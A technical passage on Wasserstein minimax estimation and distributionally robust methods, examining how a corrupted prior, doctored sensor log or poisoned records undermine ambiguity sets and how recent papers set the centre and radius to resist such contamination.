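Nguyen, Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues (2019), in *Bridging Bayesian and Minimax Mean Square Error Estimation*, measure distance by how far probability has to move. Their *Wasserstein distance* is a version of the earth mover's distance that squares each movement, averages the squares and takes the root. For two normal distributions of a single quantity, it is

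√((difference in means)² + (difference in standard deviations)²)

The data follow Y = HX + noise, where the analyst knows H. The prior for X and the noise distribution each have their own radius, so the analyst can trust one more than the other. Nguyen and colleagues say that the two centres may come from "statistical analysis or expert judgement", the two sources a causative attacker corrupts.

The problem looks too hard to solve directly, because the analyst would have to search all possible estimators and even computing a Wasserstein distance is intractable in general. Nguyen and colleagues instead bound the minimax error using two easier problems. The first gives an upper bound by restricting the analyst to affine estimators, AY + b, and giving the opponent a larger set defined only by means and covariances. The second gives a lower bound by restricting the opponent to normal distributions.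 Both are convex programs, and they have the same value when the centres are normal. An affine estimator is then optimal among all estimators, and the least favourable model is normal.

To compute the estimator, the analyst first finds the least favourable covariances Σ_x and Σ_w for the unknown and the noise. Nguyen and colleagues do this with a Frank–Wolfe algorithm, which repeatedly replaces the objective with a linear approximation, finds the best covariances for that, and moves part of the way towards them. It runs orders of magnitude faster than general-purpose solvers. The means stay at their assumed values μ_x and μ_w, and the ordinary Bayesian formula gives the rest:

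A = Σ_x Hᵀ (H Σ_x Hᵀ + Σ_w)⁻¹

b = μ_x − A(Hμ_x + μ_w)

With one unknown and one measurement, the analyst doesn't need the algorithm and can add each radius to the corresponding standard deviation, then compute the estimate as usual. Unlike the divergence set, this set changes the estimate, because a larger radius around the prior shifts weight to the data, and a larger radius around the noise model shifts weight to the prior.

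### A centre that the attacker chose

All these sets are centered on the assumed model, and in a causative attack, the attacker has corrupted that model. The guarantee holds only if the radius is large enough for the set to include the true model.

In the earlier example, a dishonest engineer moved a prior's centre from 10 to 13, a Wasserstein distance of 3. The prior has a standard deviation of 0.5, and ten readings average 10. The table gives the minimax estimate for several radii around the engineer's prior, assuming the noise model is correct. The last three columns are average squared errors.

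| Radius | Estimate after the lie | Guaranteed error | Actual error after the lie | Error if the engineer is honest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.86 | 0.071 | 0.806 | 0.071 |
| 0.5 | 10.27 | 0.091 | 0.159 | 0.085 |
| 1 | 10.13 | 0.096 | 0.108 | 0.092 |
| 3 | 10.02 | 0.099 | 0.099 | 0.098 |

Even a radius of 0.5 removes most of the damage, although the guarantee is then false. A radius of 3 makes the guarantee true, but the analyst then gives the engineer's advice almost no weight. Even when the engineer is honest, the advice barely reduces the error below the 0.100 that the readings alone would give.

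Covering a corrupt sensor model can add far more error when there has been no attack. Suppose the sensor reads 2 units low and someone has edited the log to hide it. The average of 100 readings has a noise standard deviation of 0.1, but the radius for the noise must be 2 to cover the hidden shift. If the pressure is 10 and the readings average 8, an analyst with an honest prior (mean 10, standard deviation 1) who uses this radius reports 9.63 instead of 8.02. If nobody has edited the log, using this radius raises the average squared error from 0.01 to 0.66.

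A doctored gain is worse still for this method, because the gain is H, which Nguyen and colleagues assume the analyst knows. Treating the missing fifth of the signal as noise doesn't help, because that noise would depend on the pressure. Every model in their set has noise that is independent of the pressure, so no radius is large enough to include the true model. Nguyen and colleagues cite other minimax methods that allow H to vary within limits.

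Huber's test depends on its centre in the same way. Suppose an idle sensor really averages 0.6, but an attacker has edited the records so that the analyst expects an average of 0 when the sensor is idle and 1 when it is active. Given 1,000 readings from an idle sensor, the ordinary test and the clipped test with ε = 5% each have a more than 99% chance of wrongly deciding that it is active. Clipping limits each reading's influence, but here most readings slightly favour the wrong answer. Huber's theory also covers models within a total variation distance of ε, but a distance of 5% allows the average to shift by only about 0.125, far less than the 0.6 here.

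### Choosing a radius from suspect records

Analysts often set the radius from the same records as the centre. *Learning the Center and Radius of Wasserstein Ambiguity Sets* (Guo, 2026) describes the standard method, which centres the set on the observed records and sets the radius using a bound on how far chance is likely to have moved them from the truth. With one measurement per record, the radius shrinks as 1/√N, where N is the number of records. If the technician's doctored log grows from 100 entries to 10,000, the set is still centred on the wrong model and its radius falls to a tenth of its size, while the distance to the genuine readings at a pressure of 10 stays at 2.

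For uncorrupted records, the bound can be far too cautious. With 20 measurements per record, halving the radius takes about a million times as many records. Guo therefore lets any predictive model supply the centre of the set and a second model supply the radius. The guarantee requires only that the set contain the true distribution with the stated probability. Guo calibrates the radius on held-out data, using a method that assumes these data and the new case are interchangeable. In experiments on stock ordering and investment portfolios, calibration could make the sets more reliable, but it did not consistently produce smaller radii or better decisions.

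Held-out records don't expose an attacker who has edited the whole log, because they agree with the other entries and calibrating on them still gives a small radius. An attacker can also make the set too wide to be useful. *Distributionally Robust Federated Learning with Outlier Resilience* (2025) notes that outliers move the observed distribution so far from the true one that only a large radius can include the true one. If 5% of log entries read 100 when they should be near 10, the ordinary earth mover's distance between the two distributions is about 0.05 × 90 = 4.5. The paper instead uses a distance that can adjust the set's centre before measuring how far away another model is.

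Li, Diakonikolas and Diakonikolas (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination*, argue against widening the set to absorb corrupt training data. Like Blanchet and colleagues, they treat past corruption and future change separately. They prove that an earlier method, which put both into a single set, concentrates on the records with the largest losses as the allowance for future change shrinks to zero. With 10% of the records corrupt, the worst model in the set omits the tenth that fit best and keeps the outliers, the opposite of what a robust estimator should do.

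Their alternative cleans the centre first and keeps the radius for future change. For certain losses, including absolute error in a linear prediction, the worst case over a Wasserstein set has a simple form:

average loss on clean data + ρ × size of the prediction weights

where ρ is the radius. The second term needs no data. The analyst can fit the first by replacing ordinary averages with filtered ones, as with other models. If the predictors have bounded variance, the error is again of order √ε, however many predictors there are. This is a real answer to partial poisoning, but it does nothing for an analyst who has only an expert's number.

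Other recent work relies on clean records or on knowing how the data went wrong. Chen, Berrett and colleagues (2026), in *Bulk-Calibrated Credal Ambiguity Sets*, fit the centre to clean records and prepare for a fraction ε of arbitrary outcomes later. The worst-case loss is then

(1 − ε) × average loss + ε × largest possible loss

If losses have no upper limit, the second term is infinite and every decision looks equally bad. Chen and colleagues therefore use the records to find a region that contains most outcomes, apply the formula inside it, and bound the rest separately. If the average squared error is 0.01 and the largest squared error in the region is 9, the worst-case average inside the region under 5% contamination is 0.46. With 1,000 records set aside to calibrate the region, the analyst can be 95% confident only that it contains at least 95.7% of outcomes. Poisoned records would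 corrupt the region as well as the centre.

*Is Noisy Data a Blessing in Disguise?* (2025) considers data altered by a known noise process. Its ambiguity set contains every clean distribution that the process would turn into one close to the observed data. An analyst who knew that someone had added a fifth of the applied pressure to every log entry could correct for it in the same way, but analysts seldom know how an attacker has changed the data.

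To keep an attacker from changing the radius, the analyst must take it from a source the attacker has not reached. Guo's result allows the analyst to take the centre from that source too. Suppose the factory's specification gives the gain of this type of sensor as between 0.75 and 1.05. Readings that average 8 then imply a pressure between 7.6 and 10.7, apart from noise. If the analyst reports the midpoint, 9.1, the error is at most about 1.5, regardless of what anyone has written in the calibration log.
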